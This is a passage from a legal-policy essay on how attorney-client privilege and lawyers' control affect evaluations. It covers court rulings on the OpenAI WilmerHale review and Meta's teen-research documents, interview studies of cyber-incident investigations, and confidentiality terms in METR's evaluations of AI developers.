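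The shareholders then argued in a petition that the decision still let them question witnesses about facts learned from the investigations. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the judges rejected the petition on November 6, 2025, saying that nobody had distinguished testimony from documents and that their ruling covered the whole order. They had not held that facts become privileged, and their opinion repeated the *Upjohn* rule that a party cannot conceal a fact by telling it to a lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors’ Info Bid* (2025) reports that the full court declined to rehear the case on November 21, leaving the ruling in place.

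### Privilege as a sword and a shield

A company can also waive privilege without showing the report to anyone, by relying on it in court. Suppose a developer's model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, and the victims sue for negligence. The developer may call its engineers to testify that its safeguards were reasonable, and this does not waive privilege over an evaluation just because the evaluation is relevant. But if the developer tells the jury that its safeguards were reasonable because an outside evaluator approved them, it can waive the privilege, because the victims need to see what the evaluator wrote.

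Lawyers call this the rule against using privilege as both a sword and a shield. The Ninth Circuit applied it in 1992, holding that the oil company Pennzoil could not defend its position on a tax question by citing its lawyers' advice while refusing to let its opponent, Chevron, examine that advice. A company usually has to choose between disclosing the advice and dropping the argument. A judge can also keep the argument from the jury on other grounds, without deciding whether the company waived privilege, as happened to OpenAI in 2026.

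OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, and agreed four days later to bring him back. On December 8, a special committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. This was a governance review, not a technical assessment. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, read more than 30,000 documents and evaluated the company's decisions.

OpenAI announced the results on March 8, 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In its published summary, OpenAI said WilmerHale had found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board, rather than concerns about product safety or security, led to his dismissal. The firm also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the interviews or the analysis behind these findings.

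Accounts differ on whether WilmerHale wrote a full report. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* called this a key question while the review was under way. It also cited Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, as saying that boards favour law-firm investigations because privilege protects the problems they uncover. OpenAI's summary mentions only that WilmerHale briefed the committee several times. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, says that the review produced no written report. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), summarising a Reuters story, says in passing that OpenAI "has not made the report public", which implies that a report exists. The *New Yorker* account is more specific and fits OpenAI's description, so there was probably no written report.

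Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, claiming that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. In February 2026 he asked the court to keep the findings of WilmerHale's review from the jury. According to PYMNTS, he objected that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting his side's ability to examine the review's scope and independence. He also argued that jurors might rely on WilmerHale's reputation instead of judging the facts themselves.

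In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, March 25, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed to exclude the evidence. She allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She also saw no basis for admitting the press release about the results or the board's resolutions.

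She reasoned that references to the scope or nature of the review would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". Musk had complained that OpenAI was disclosing privileged material selectively, but she did not find that OpenAI had waived privilege, and the order did not give him any of the withheld material. In the same order, she barred OpenAI's witnesses from describing the decisions of two state attorneys general who had not objected to its restructuring. She again wanted to avoid a mini-trial, and nobody from either office was due to testify. That ruling did not concern privilege, which suggests that she was mainly worried about evidence the other side could not test.

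OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted that finding. The verdict therefore did not depend on the WilmerHale review.

The order came two years after OpenAI had given the public its summary, and it restricted what the company could tell a jury. The sword-and-shield rule likewise governs what a party may argue in litigation, not what a company may say in a press release. A developer could therefore publish a favourable conclusion from a privileged safety evaluation and keep the rest confidential, at least until it wanted to use that conclusion in its defence.

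## When lawyers' advice changes the research itself

A company can also lose the right to withhold a communication under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications used to further a crime or fraud and, in some courts, similar misconduct. A company that asks its lawyer whether last year's safety claims were false can keep that conversation confidential, but not one in which it asks for help making next year's false claims harder to detect. Privilege lets clients describe a bad plan to a lawyer, who may talk them out of it, and using the lawyer to carry out the plan defeats that purpose.

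An opponent who invokes the exception must show the purpose of a communication it has not read. It can first ask the judge to review the documents privately, and the standard for this is fairly low. In an AI copyright case against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge* granted such a review in February 2025. The plaintiffs needed only enough facts to support a reasonable person's good-faith belief that the documents might reveal evidence that the exception applied.

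To obtain the documents, the opponent needs stronger proof. In the District of Columbia, it must show probable cause that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and misused the advice. Probable cause means reasonable grounds for believing something, which can require less than showing that it is probably true. In a 2007 case about the music service Napster, the Ninth Circuit used a higher standard, requiring the opponent to show that the exception more likely than not applies.

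### Four documents about teenage users

Courts in Washington and California have disagreed about how the exception applies to the same four Meta documents. In the documents, dated between November 12, 2022, and July 7, 2023, Meta researchers recounted what lawyers had told them about studies of harm to teenagers.

Meta's own staff did this research, but the exception depends on what the lawyers advised and why, not on who employs the researcher. A law firm directing an outside assessor can also narrow the questions or ask for changes to a draft, and the company would probably claim privilege over those instructions too.

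The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over the four documents in discovery. In 2025 the District pointed out that they might contain legal advice, and Meta took them back as privileged. The District then asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that Meta could not withhold them. She read them privately, and the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated October 23, 2025, describes their contents:

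- In Documents 1 and 2, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them.
- In Document 3, researchers discussed the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- In Document 4, researchers recounted legal advice about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

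The District argued that Meta had waived privilege when its president of global affairs denied, in a 2021 interview, that the company commissions research and then buries it when it dislikes the implications. Williams rejected this argument because the interview disclosed no legal advice and Meta had not given it to gain an advantage in litigation. The District also argued that the researchers' pretrial testimony had waived privilege because it contradicted the documents. But the researchers had answered only general questions about lawyers' involvement, without revealing any particular advice, so this was not a waiver either. A company can therefore deny something in public and still withhold privileged messages that seem to contradict the denial.

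The District won on the crime-fraud exception. Both sides accepted that the documents contained privileged communications, so Williams assumed they did. She relied on earlier cases that extend the exception to misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Meta had been a defendant in a large group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health since at least October 2022, before the date of the first document. Its lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block", "limit" and "update" their research, specifically to limit the company's liability. Williams found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed this advice to obscure its liability in those lawsuits. She noted that she was not deciding whether Meta had actually done so.

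Meta called the conversations routine and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Williams's order did not examine whether the original versions still existed, which two courts in California treated as the central question.

### The California rulings

On January 12, 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who was managing discovery in the federal lawsuits, ruled that the exception did not apply to the four documents. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes his reasoning at length but uses the later date that Westlaw gives for the ruling.

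Kang agreed with the plaintiffs in principle, holding that privilege need not cover a lawyer's advice to commit spoliation, which is the destruction or alteration of evidence that a party has a duty to keep. California's professional rules forbid lawyers to give such advice. Kang then looked for lost evidence and found none.

Documents 1 and 2 concerned the proposal for the MYST study. Researchers had discussed changing its wording but did not, and Meta had produced seven versions of the study. The disputed messages in Document 3 showed at most that lawyers had discussed redesigning the study, and did not mention altering evidence. Document 4 was the plaintiffs' best example, because the lawyers had suggested several changes to a set of slides and the slides had changed. But Meta confirmed that it had kept the earlier versions.

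Kang ordered Meta to produce the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice so that the plaintiffs could compare them, but the advice itself stayed confidential. He left the plaintiffs free to try again if Meta failed to produce the earlier versions or they did not exist. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that he rejected the exception again on May 18 but ordered Meta to produce the original slides.

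This solution shows an opponent what changed but not why. The reason may matter to a jury, which would probably think worse of a company that removed a figure to hide it from investigators than of one that removed it because the figure was wrong.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees similar cases in a Los Angeles state court, also rejected the exception, on January 15. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes her ruling. She held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on how to direct future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish the findings, provided that nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Opponents can tell a jury that a company changed its research or never published it, but they cannot see the legal advice that may have led to the decision.

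Differences in law and evidence explain some of the disagreement. Kang noted that the District of Columbia and the Ninth Circuit define the exception differently. He also considered sworn statements from Meta employees, which the Chamber says Williams refused to consider.

### Ordinary advice or obscured evidence

The Chamber, a federation of businesses, filed its brief with NetChoice, a trade association for online companies, when Meta asked the District's Court of Appeals to intervene. They mainly argue that Williams treated ordinary legal work as misconduct. Company lawyers routinely warn employees that an opponent may one day read their notes. They correct drafts that present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, and tell staff not to write things like "this is negligence". Such advice can make a case against the company harder to prove. If advice that obscures liability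 is misconduct, the Chamber argues, almost any advice about reducing legal risk could lose its protection. The Chamber would remove that protection only if there were evidence that the client wanted help with spoliation or some other unlawful concealment.

The District argued that Meta, on legal advice, had blocked research and had researchers alter it in order to obstruct law enforcement investigations. This argument does not depend on anyone having destroyed a file, because a passage that survives only in an old draft is harder for an investigator to find than one in the final study. Meta had kept the earlier slides, for example, but had not produced them before Kang's order.

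The Chamber is right that Williams's reasoning is too broad. She stressed that the lawyers wanted to limit Meta's liability, but much of the legal advice companies pay for has that aim. The Chamber's examples, however, are mostly about careless wording, while Williams described Documents 1 and 2 as concerning research that the lawyers wanted removed because investigators could use it. She could have ruled more narrowly by applying the exception only when a lawyer recommends removing an accurate finding to keep it from an investigator or a court.

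Williams refused to reconsider on January 5, 2026. Curley (2026), in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, reports that she said Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages. According to the Chamber, she also reasoned that the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud. The Chamber objects that evidence of a fraud is not the same as a step in committing one. This objection is strong because privilege covers a client's confession to a past fraud, even though the confession is evidence of it. The District would need to show that the advice helped Meta mislead consumers, and the Chamber says Williams identified no such connection.

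The Court of Appeals denied Meta's request for mandamus on July 16. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud. The denial left Williams's orders in place without endorsing her reasoning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) likewise says the court held that any error was not clear and indisputable.

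### A lawyer "with a business hat on"

In August 2026, states suing Meta went to trial in Oakland before Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had excluded evidence about the WilmerHale review from Musk's trial against OpenAI. She took a different approach to the lawyers' advice, asking whether it was legal advice at all, which did not require the states to show misconduct.

The issue first arose when the states wanted Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta wanted to exclude his account of those conversations. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused on August 21 to exclude all of it in advance. She said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and so not privileged. She would not enforce a privilege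 claim merely because "a lawyer with a business hat on" had told a researcher to change things. She still planned to consider each communication separately, and she upheld Meta's privilege claim over one document that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion.

She also explained what a witness could say when the advice was privileged. If a lawyer tells a researcher to change report A and the company publishes a revised version, A1, the lawyer's instruction may stay confidential. The researcher can still testify about what report A said, as long as the content was not legal in nature.

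Four days later, she overruled Kang and ordered Meta to remove the redactions from a chat dated July 7, 2023. The date and subject match Document 4. Instagram's product designers and their colleagues had been preparing slides on teenagers' safety for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and another executive. MLex (2026) reports that one lawyer edited the slides and at least five others joined in. They removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times. They also replaced a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried about" social media with one that they "care deeply" about it.

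One employee guessed that the lawyers did not want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. She also copied a lawyer's instruction that the slides should create no "litigation exposure risk" for the two executives. The instruction is much better evidence of the lawyers' purpose than her guess.

The executives may still have learned the figures. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that his team had moved the material it removed to later slides. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* reports that Fogu also said he was allowed to give executives the data orally and that the slides linked to reports containing it. Fogu said the presentation led to Instagram's special accounts for teenagers. Mosseri said he had not known about the lawyers' instruction and had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. Michigan Public (2026)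 quotes him as saying it "makes sense" for the people preparing such a document to want it to be accurate, but that does not explain the instruction, which was about litigation risk.

Gonzalez Rogers's approach could affect external assessments more than Williams's because an opponent only has to prove that a lawyer's comments on a draft mainly served the business, not that the lawyer helped with a fraud. But she made these rulings during a trial, and she noted that California's state courts apply a different standard. On August 26, she approved Meta's settlement with 29 states for up to $17.1 billion, so an appeals court is unlikely to review her rulings in that part of the litigation.

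### Meta reviews its own privilege claims again

The trial also raised doubts about Meta's other privilege claims. Plaintiffs had already complained in March that the company waited until months after the deadline for gathering evidence to produce more than 73,841 documents it had listed as privileged. They said they would seek sanctions, according to Law360's March chronology of the litigation.

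On August 20, Gonzalez Rogers said one of Meta's in-house lawyers was "absolutely wrong" about the standard for privilege. The states then asked her to make Meta review all its privilege claims again. Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial* quotes their argument that it seemed "actually logically impossible" for Meta to have described the wrong standard in only one document.

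The settlement ended the states' trial but not the lawsuits by individual users. On September 2, those users' lawyers asked the court to appoint an outsider, called a special master, to check the claims. According to Law360's later chronology, they argued that Meta couldn't be trusted to do this itself because the judge had called some of its redactions "entirely inappropriate".

Later in September, a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", which lawyers write for attorney-client privilege when they list withheld documents. The hats show little about whether any particular claim was wrong, and the order was not a finding that Meta had wrongly withheld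 all 300 documents.

### Four kinds of advice about research

A lawyer worried about a study might advise the company not to do it, to soften a draft, to leave out or not publish a finding, or to destroy the data. The courts' reasoning applies differently to these kinds of advice. Some entries in the table are inferences, because not every situation came up in the four documents.

| Advice | Williams (District of Columbia) | Kang (federal magistrate) | Kuhl (Los Angeles) | Gonzalez Rogers (federal trial judge) |
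|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to study a question | Exception may apply if the aim is to obscure liability in pending litigation | Probably privileged, because no evidence yet exists to destroy | Privileged | Unclear before research starts, since her remark concerned ongoing research |
| Soften a draft | Exception may apply, for the same reason | Privileged if the company keeps and produces both versions | Privileged if the company neither destroys nor conceals the evidence | Usually business advice, so not privileged |
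| Withhold a finding | Exception may apply, for the same reason | Privileged if the original finding remains available to opponents | Privileged if the company simply does not publish it, but not if it conceals it in litigation | Not privileged when lawyers removed data from the Instagram slides |
| Destroy data | Exception would very probably apply if the data were relevant to litigation | Exception could apply | Outside the protection she described | Not decided |

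Suppose families are suing an AI developer because its chatbot encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The developer's law firm tells an outside evaluator to drop a planned test of how often this happens. Under Kuhl's reasoning, the families could point out that the developer never ran the test, but they could not see the law firm's instruction. They would also have no earlier result to compare with the final report. A company that drops the test may therefore be safer in court than one that runs it and rewords the result, even though it learns less about its product.

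Suppose the evaluator does run the test. Its draft says the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 30 of 100 conversations, but after the law firm comments, the final report says only that this "sometimes" happened. Kang's solution would give the families both versions. That worked in the Meta case because Meta's research and slides were open to discovery, and only the messages about legal advice were in dispute. If the developer successfully claimed privilege over the whole assessment, it could withhold both versions, and the families could not make the comparison Kang relied on. None of the Meta rulings decided what a court should do in that situation.

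## What lawyers' control does to the assessments

The Meta rulings concern four documents about one company's own research. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Schwarcz and colleagues, draws on interviews about responses to cyberattacks and gives a much wider view of how lawyers affect outside assessors. It concludes that lawyers' efforts to keep an investigation confidential can leave a company less able to prevent the next attack.

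### Sixty-nine interviews

The researchers interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper based on the same interviews, lists 28 lawyers, 20 assessors, 16 people who worked in insurance and five others, including regulators.

The researchers relied heavily on insurers' panels to find interviewees. These panels are lists of law firms and assessors whose fees an insurer has agreed to pay. The researchers approached all ten law firms that appeared on more than two of 24 panels. They also emailed the heads of cybersecurity practices at large law firms and followed up recommendations from earlier interviewees. They interviewed lawyers from 70 percent of the law firms that worked with more than two major insurers, and assessors from 65 percent of the equivalent security firms.

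Each interview took place by video and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. At least two researchers attended, and one of them tried to write down the answers word for word. Schwarcz and colleagues write that they made no recordings, because early conversations suggested that people would feel uncomfortable or drop out, but Woods and colleagues write that they recorded anyone who agreed in writing. Either way, some quotations come from notes and may not be exact.

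Twenty-three of the lawyers discussed a fixed set of topics, and the researchers coded their answers to 24 questions, such as whether the lawyer discouraged formal reports. Appendix A of the law review article gives the results. A table in *Lessons Lost* also covers 24 practices and opinions, showing whether each lawyer agreed with a statement, disagreed or gave a qualified answer. Entries are blank where the researchers were not confident of the lawyer's view. The researchers then sent participants a written summary of the findings and made several minor changes based on the replies.

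Interviews like these can explain how a practice works and why people say they follow it, but they cannot establish how common it is or what causes it, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers did not interview companies' in-house general counsel, who might have known whether the engineers eventually received the findings, and did not record how many people declined to be interviewed. Those who took part had a reason not to blame their own profession for bad results.

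### Investigations that end without a report

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged the assessor to write a final report, and about half normally told the assessor not to. One assessor estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5 percent of cases, because the report would have to record everything the client had done wrong. The lawyers' answers suggest that reports are more common than that across the industry.

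Many of the lawyers blamed the Capital One and Rutter's decisions. One said that about 75 percent of cases produced a written report before Capital One, and at least 75 percent now produce none. Another explained that opponents will fight hard to get a report, so it is much easier to tell them there isn't one.

Published legal advice supports these accounts. Milch (2021), in *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity*, quotes a blog post about the Clark Hill ruling in which Debevoise, the law firm that had advised Capital One, told companies to "consider having" no investigative reports at all. Milch, a former general counsel of Verizon, accepts that this is sound advice for litigation but thinks it makes investigations less useful.

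Court rulings may not be the only cause. Woods and colleagues found that insurers typically pay assessors about 30 percent less than the market rate, which gives assessors less reason to write a long report that nobody has asked for. Still, the threat of lawsuits seems to matter. Woods, giving an informed impression rather than a measurement, told the news site The Stack that the most extreme practices are much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over breaches are less important.

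Law firms also differ in their attitudes to written reports. Some interviewees used the term "breach mill" for firms that handle thousands of incidents a year, mostly through insurers' panels, at lower hourly rates and with much the same procedure each time. Lawyers at firms that specialised in this work were the most likely to oppose written reports. Larger firms with long-term clients were more willing to decide case by case. Four law firms held 38 percent of the relationships with insurers that Woods and colleagues counted, and one firm was on the panels of about 80 percent of the insurers, so a few firms' habits can affect a large share of investigations.

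The firms that worry most about litigation mostly handle small incidents, which are less likely to lead to expensive lawsuits. Schwarcz and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the vast majority of cyber incidents never reach court, and that few of the resulting lawsuits get to discovery. In slides presenting their paper, Woods and colleagues add that insurers developed their procedures when stolen personal data was the main source of claims. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, has since replaced it and carries a lower risk of litigation.

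Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms stress privilege partly because it keeps them in charge. This is plausible, but the direct evidence comes from interviewees whose interests compete with those firms', including lawyers at more expensive firms.

The decision to write a report also depends on what the assessor finds. Lawyers were more willing to commission one when the intruder had got past strong defences, and less willing when security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. One lawyer asked for a full report only if the intruder had stolen no personal information whose theft the company would have to disclose. The companies with the most to learn may therefore have the least detailed records, and anyone who later studies the surviving reports will get too favourable a picture of corporate security.

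A two-track investigation would give the engineers a report of their own, but none of the lawyers interviewed recommended it as a way to protect confidentiality. They considered it too expensive and unnecessary. Target's two tracks largely succeeded in court, but the company, unlike most, had to pay for one of the two investigations anyway. The payment card industry requires a company that loses card data to let an approved investigator examine the breach and to share the results.

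### Advice by word of mouth

Without a report, the client still has to learn what to fix. Most of the lawyers preferred that assessors give their recommendations orally or in a slide presentation. Others had the assessor report to them and then wrote their own memo for the client, which they thought a court was more likely to treat as privileged.

Assessors told Schwarcz and colleagues that lawyers made mistakes or left things out when they passed on technical advice, and compared the process to the game of telephone. Some advice is also impossible to give aloud, such as one assessor's example of 7,000 internet addresses that a client needs to block or allow. The same assessor said repairs can take so long that the employee who heard the briefing may have left before they are finished. Another said IT directors use written reports to get money from senior management, which they cannot do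 if the findings go only to the lawyers.

Lawyers and assessors disagreed about how much harm this does. Most assessors expected lasting damage to the company's security. Most lawyers thought clients were just as likely to follow oral advice as written advice, although a sizable minority disagreed. The researchers did not check which repairs companies had made, so the interviews cannot show which group is right.

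Several lawyers keep recommendations out of the reports they do allow, because an opponent could point to any that the client did not follow. Some also said that the recommendations are often worthless because assessors copy them from earlier reports.

Two lawyers did ask for recommendations in writing. One thought a judge would see leaving them out of the report as an obvious attempt to hide information from the people suing.

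### Changes to the wording

Nearly every lawyer interviewed expected to work on the report with the assessor and to ask for changes to phrases that an opponent could quote. One told assessors to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Some lawyers went through drafts line by line on a video call. They usually asked the assessor to include only facts.

Lawyers and assessors did not always agree on what counted as a fact. A former assessor described arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. An engineer reading the report needs to know if a server is vulnerable, but a jury could take the word to mean that the company had been careless, which the assessor may not have intended.

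Some assessors now censor themselves. One said that if a client lacks two-factor authentication, or uses a password as weak as "passw0rd", the assessor should never comment on it, especially in writing, because the emails might come out in discovery. A comparison of drafts, like the one Judge Kang ordered in the Meta case, would not reveal these omissions, because the comments never appear in any draft.

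### A new assessor, kept at a distance

After the Capital One decision, some lawyers concluded that a company should not use its regular security firm to investigate a breach. A new firm has to learn how the network is built while an intruder may still be inside it, and negotiating its contract can take time in the first hours. One assessor worried that lawyers might choose an obscure newcomer over an established firm.

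According to the abstract of *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers often insist on hiring unfamiliar assessors. But Woods and colleagues report that only a minority of the lawyers thought the company should hire an entirely new firm. When the regular firm stayed, the lawyers usually ended its monitoring contract and wrote a new one for the investigation, sometimes with a different team from the same firm. The evidence that lawyers discourage written reports is therefore stronger than the evidence that they replace assessors.

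All but one of the lawyers used regular, often daily, meetings to keep control of the investigation. Most accepted that sending communications through the law firm made the work less efficient, even though assessors could usually settle purely technical matters with the client's engineers. Lawyers often had the engineers who knew the network best leave a call once they had given the assessor the information needed. Those engineers then missed the discussion of what it meant and could not correct misunderstandings.

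Delay can also destroy evidence. Some traces of an attack last only a short time, and one assessor said they might be gone before the lawyers had approved a request for them.

Lawyers' control over future work gives assessors another reason to be cautious. A few law firms choose the assessor in a large number of cases, and one assessor said upsetting them could be devastating for business. Another called the lawyer "the most important client". New case managers at that assessor's firm learn to pay more attention to the lawyer's wishes than to the company's. Assessors were wary of suggesting tests the lawyers had not requested, so an investigation may miss a problem because it falls outside the lawyers' instructions.

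### What insurers, auditors and regulators hear

Insurers pay for many of these investigations but almost never receive the assessor's written findings. According to Woods and colleagues, one of the largest American cyber insurers saw a report in less than 5 percent of claims. The other claims include some in which nobody wrote a report and some in which the lawyers withheld one.

Lawyers usually brief insurers by telephone. An insurance broker told Schwarcz and colleagues that some lawyers show insurers slides but will not hand over copies or allow photographs. Insurers complained that the information was often wrong or too vague to help them work out which security measures prevent losses. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter redesigned how the company assessed the risk, working from personal understanding, "not from real data".

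Confidentiality is only part of the explanation. Insurers often accept the arrangement because they would also have to pay if an opponent used the report in a lawsuit. Some worry about losing customers if they demand more. One insurer said most insurers would not know how to read a technical report or what to do with it. Another asked clients about the incident after paying the claim, when they no longer had to fear that it would be refused, and still learned little.

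An insurer that insists can get more information. One foreign insurer refused to pay until it saw the report, and the client handed it over. Another insurer had drafted a policy that would require customers to share all assessors' reports, but was not yet pressing them to accept it.

Lawyers were more reluctant to give documents to auditors than to the other outsiders in the study. They preferred to answer factual questions orally. When one auditor asked whether the intruder had reached the system that held the financial records, the lawyer said no but supplied no evidence, so the auditor could not check the answer.

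Lawyers' responses to regulators depended on how much power the agency had over the client. One lawyer always complied with requests from the SEC because the client would have to deal with it again. Many thought it was not worth cooperating with the FTC, which they considered either too understaffed to bring a case or equally harsh whether or not a company cooperated. One regulator rarely obtained reports but could often tell without them whether a company had broken the law. That may be enough to enforce a rule, but it does little to help the agency warn other companies how the attack worked.

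### The lawyers' defence

Lawyers argue that people speak and write more frankly when they do not expect an opponent to read their words. The study gives this argument some support. If the lawyer who estimated the effect of Capital One is typical, companies produced far more written reports when their lawyers trusted privilege to protect them. Fear of discovery is also why the assessor will not comment on a weak password.

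But this is evidence for the value of dependable confidentiality, not for the value of having lawyers run the investigation. Under the present rules, a lawyer may have to withhold a frank report from the engineers to keep it confidential. Because lawyers cannot be sure that a court will uphold privilege, they often prevent a frank report from being written at all, so the company gets neither candid findings nor a record of them.

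The worry about misleading quotations also has some basis. One preliminary report described a company as having "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", which goes well beyond explaining how an intruder got in. The interviews show that some lawyers object to plain technical statements as well as to exaggeration, but not how often quotations like this one mislead a court.

Hiring a new assessor can also have security benefits. The regular firm may have recommended the defences that failed, and it has an interest in playing down its mistakes. Milch adds that a breach specialist may have more expertise than the firm a company can afford for everyday work, and that an insurer will probably pay for it. These arguments are reasonable, but neither they nor the complaints about unfamiliar assessors are based on a comparison of results. The right choice may depend on the incident, because familiarity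 matters most while an intruder is still active and independence matters more once the company wants to know who was at fault.

Lawyers also claim to be good at coordinating the people involved in a response. Some assessors reply that sending everything through a lawyer causes delays. At an online workshop where Woods and colleagues tested their account of the insurance system, one participant argued that agreeing contracts and prices in advance saves a company from negotiating them during a crisis. The researchers accept that this helps, especially for companies with few resources and no plan of their own. They consider the overall effect of putting lawyers in charge hard to evaluate, and suggest that future research measure results such as how long it takes to contain an attack.

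### Tests before anything has gone wrong

An evaluation of an AI model before its release most closely resembles a security test before any breach. The study found much weaker effects for these tests. Most of the lawyers tried to establish confidentiality for them, usually by having the law firm sign the contract, although several doubted that a court would accept the claim. In an early account of the project, Schwarcz and colleagues had suggested that companies might avoid security audits because they could not keep the results privileged. Most people they interviewed thought this was a risk in theory but not in practice, because the benefits of finding weaknesses early far outweighed the legal danger.

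Some lawyers did interfere with the results. One reviewed assessments before the client saw them and removed dramatic language and deadlines that seemed unrealistic. Another received a penetration test with terrible results and told the assessor to leave the report as a draft. A third said that assessors' findings were often "toned down" and that particularly negative reports never reached the client.

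Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that confidentiality has only a limited effect on security work before a breach. The interviews support this better for whether companies run tests than for what they learn from them. Only a few lawyers described withholding or softening results, but those cases are serious because a company that never sees its worst test result cannot fix the problems it revealed and may believe it passed.

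If AI developers behave like these companies, they will probably keep commissioning evaluations even when they cannot expect privilege. But one of the companies' reasons may not apply to AI. A lawyer in the study thought an assessment was very unlikely to identify the weakness that later caused an incident, whereas AI evaluations often test directly for the harm that a future lawsuit would be about. If an evaluator measures how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, and a user's family later sues over that, the result is obviously relevant. The developer's lawyers would have more reason to soften the report than most of the lawyers in the study did. This is an inference from cybersecurity, since the interviews were not about AI.

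Insurers could bring the same arrangements to AI more directly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, recommends that the response to AI failures copy much of the cyber model, with its hotline and approved lawyers. It adds that someone must also be able to step in when an AI agent is leaking data or making unauthorised decisions, which lawyers and public relations consultants cannot do. An insurer following this plan could let these responders speak freely to the developer's engineers, and could require a written account of the cause. If the insurer copies the cyber model completely, a law firm will probably decide whether either happens.

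## What litigants can obtain of external AI evaluations

Breach lawyers almost always recommend that their own firm join the contract with the assessor. It is much less clear whether AI developers do the same with evaluators, because little information is public. The best-documented agreements are those of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and publishes many of its findings. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had helped negotiate METR's agreements for a risk assessment of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but it represented METR, not a developer.

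This is weak evidence that developers keep lawyers out of their evaluations. A developer that used a law firm to keep a test confidential would have little reason to announce it, and the evaluator would probably have promised not to. DLA Piper's legal red teaming shows that some companies buy tests of AI products from lawyers. The confidentiality of publicly known evaluations comes mostly from contracts the evaluators signed, rather than from a law firm's involvement.

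### What evaluators agree not to publish

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI provided a version of the model without safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR (2026) reported an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and said it changed no conclusions in response to their review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

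OpenAI's lawyers read the draft, but that alone would not make the evaluation privileged. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the lawyers wanted its findings in order to give legal advice.

METR negotiated more freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed four developers. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. They had no right to approve the public report, but a company could leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The private reports may therefore be more useful than the public one to someone suing a developer.

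Anthropic used its redaction right much more heavily in the autumn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with researchers between August 12 and October 29. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The contract let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

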